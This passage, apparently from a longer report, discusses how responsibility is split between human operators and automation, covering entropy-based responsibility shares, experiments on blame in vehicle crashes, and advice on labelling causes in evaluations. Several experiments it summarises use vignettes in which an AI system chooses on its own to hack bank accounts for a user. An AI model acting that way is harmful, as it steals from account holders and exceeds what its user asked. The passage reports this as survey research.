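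where H(Z) is the entropy of the action finally taken, and H(Z | automation) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows everything the automation measured, inferred and selected. The model attributes all of this remaining unpredictability to the human.

Suppose a controller recommends starting a second chiller on half of all afternoons and leaving it off on the other half. An operator makes the final decision and follows 90% of each kind of recommendation. The chiller then starts on half of all afternoons, so H(Z) is one bit. For someone who knows the recommendation, the remaining entropy is

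−0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1) = 0.47 bits.

The operator's share is 47%, even though they reject only one recommendation in ten. If the operator had to follow every recommendation, the remaining entropy would be zero, and so would the share, even if the operator were formally in charge.

The share measures the operator's influence, not usefulness. An operator who rejected a random tenth of the recommendations would also have a share of 47%. One who did the opposite of every recommendation would have a share of zero, because the recommendation would still determine the action. In Douer and Meyer's example, a person decides whether to fire at objects that an automated weapon has classified. When the automation was three times as good as the person at recognising targets, the person's share was below 10% if the person's weighting of the different mistakes was similar to the automation's,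 but 40–50% if it was very different. A large share can therefore come from different priorities rather than better information.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli dairy with 30 milk tanks. When an alert indicates that a tank is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a full tank is empty, but more than 99.9% of alerts are correct. The operators estimated that their own memory of whether a tank was empty was right about 90% of the time.

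When an operator suspects that an alert is false, the tank is still empty in about 99.8% of cases. A needless check costs 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a full tank costs 5,040 on average. The expected cost is therefore about 748 shekels for checking and 11 for flushing. The best policy is to obey every alert and flush, which gives the operator no share of the responsibility.

The researchers then asked five employees about a morning when an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held the operator fully responsible, and a production worker took a similar view. Douer and colleagues compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's actions by their character rather than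 their circumstances.

The managers had a point, though. In the story, the shift manager had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a call to him might have saved the milk. The operator's action also meets the "but for" test of causation, because the detergent would not have entered the milk if the operator had not pressed the button. The share of zero is an average over all the alerts that a sensible operator would obey, nearly all of which were correct. It shows that the dairy shouldn't rely on its operators to catch false alerts, but not what would have happened if this operator had called the shift manager.

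The same problem affects any share between zero and one. The chiller operator's 47% covers both afternoons when the operator rejected the recommendation and afternoons when they accepted it without thinking about it. Assigning the operator 47% of the blame for one breakdown would ignore which of these happened that afternoon. Douer and Meyer designed their measure to compare possible systems in advance, and distinguish it from measures that assess a known set of actions afterwards, as Audita does.

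### How observers assign blame

Before the Tempe crash, Awad, Levine and colleagues had tested how people judge similar cases (*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, 2018). In their first study, 786 Americans read about a car with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene. Each driver was either a human or a machine. In one story, the second driver wrongly took over and killed a pedestrian. In another, the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

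| Main driver and second driver | What went wrong | Human's rating | Machine's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, human | The human took over wrongly | 87 | 16 |
| Human, machine | The machine took over wrongly | 19 | 84 |
| Machine, human | Neither avoided the pedestrian | 73 | 57 |
| Human, machine | Neither avoided the pedestrian | 78 | 53 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both failed, they blamed the machine less. The presence of a human seems to have lowered the machine's blame rating, because two machines that made the same mistakes were rated about 68 each. A second study, with 779 participants, found the same pattern. A machine driving alone was rated 76, while one that made the same mistake under a human supervisor was rated about 60.

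Awad and colleagues checked whether people excused the machine because they thought it less capable, but participants rated humans and machines as equally competent. In a third study, with 973 participants, the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, and the difference between human and machine disappeared. The effect may therefore depend on a clear mistake.

Carro and Lagnado's experiments involve a different kind of harm, in which an AI system hacks bank accounts after a conversation with a user. In their second study, about 160 people from the UK and the US each read one of three versions of the scenario. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI (82 to 62). The AI scored higher when the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack (80 to 51), and when the AI chose both the goal and the method (78 to 48).

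In the next study, the researchers swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. A human who carried out an explicit instruction to hack scored more than 80 as a cause, compared with 62 for an AI that had done the same. An AI that gave the instruction scored below 60, compared with 82 for a human. Participants therefore treated the human as the main cause in both roles. When the instruction was only to make money, they gave the higher rating to whoever chose to hack, whether human or AI.

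The way the researchers described the system also affected the ratings. In their fifth study, they divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user asked only for money, the user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, although the user's action was the same. In the fourth study, adding the AI's developer to the story also reduced the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged.

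These results don't support a general rule that people blame machines less than humans. Carro and Lagnado also cite two studies of automated vehicles in which people blamed the systems more than the humans. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the bias by adding a fixed amount to the machine's score.

### Labelling causes in an evaluation

Evaluators rely on similar judgements when they ask someone to assign causes to takeovers or crashes, as the Munich researchers did. The participants in these experiments were members of the public who read short stories, and an expert with full recordings may be less easily swayed by the same things. But a biased label can do more damage than a biased survey answer, because it becomes part of the software's record. Suppose the software and the safety driver both fail in 100 crashes, and the form allows only one cause per crash. If annotators choose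 the driver in 60 of them, the software's record contains 40 crashes, although the software would have crashed all 100 times without a driver.

Allowing several causes and asking separate questions would help. An annotator could record who was in control at each moment, whether harm would have occurred without the takeover, and whether anyone broke a rule. Carro and Lagnado's participants seem to have separated such questions. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user a blame score of 87 and the AI 47, but they judged the harm about as likely without the user (24) as without the AI (22), which is consistent with both being necessary.

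Answers to counterfactual questions are still opinions, so an evaluator should check them against a replay or a physical calculation where possible, as with the water at Three Mile Island. When the user had asked only for money, participants thought the harm more likely without the user (41) than without the AI (19), even though the AI in the story acted on the user's request.

When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty in their simulated incidents and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of them. Two companies could therefore label the same takeover differently without either making an error, unless they use the same published standard. They would also need to use the same list of possible causes, because dividing the software into "perception" and "planning" might draw blame away from the driver, as dividing the AI did in Carro and Lagnado's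 study.

An evaluator can measure some of this bias directly. Annotators could read a reconstruction of each crash that calls the two controllers A and B, and a random half of them could also be told which one was the person. Any clear difference between the two groups' answers would come from being told this, since both groups read about the same events.

Replacing the annotators with a language model might not help. In Du and Chen's tests, language models named a culprit in every accident that was nobody's fault, even though the instructions offered "none" as an answer. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may do better. No annotator, human or machine, can make up for a log that leaves out what happened physically. Two simulated incidents had identical command logs, but in one of them a lock had stopped the second machine from moving. Anyone who read only the commands would have to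 give both incidents the same verdict and would get one wrong.
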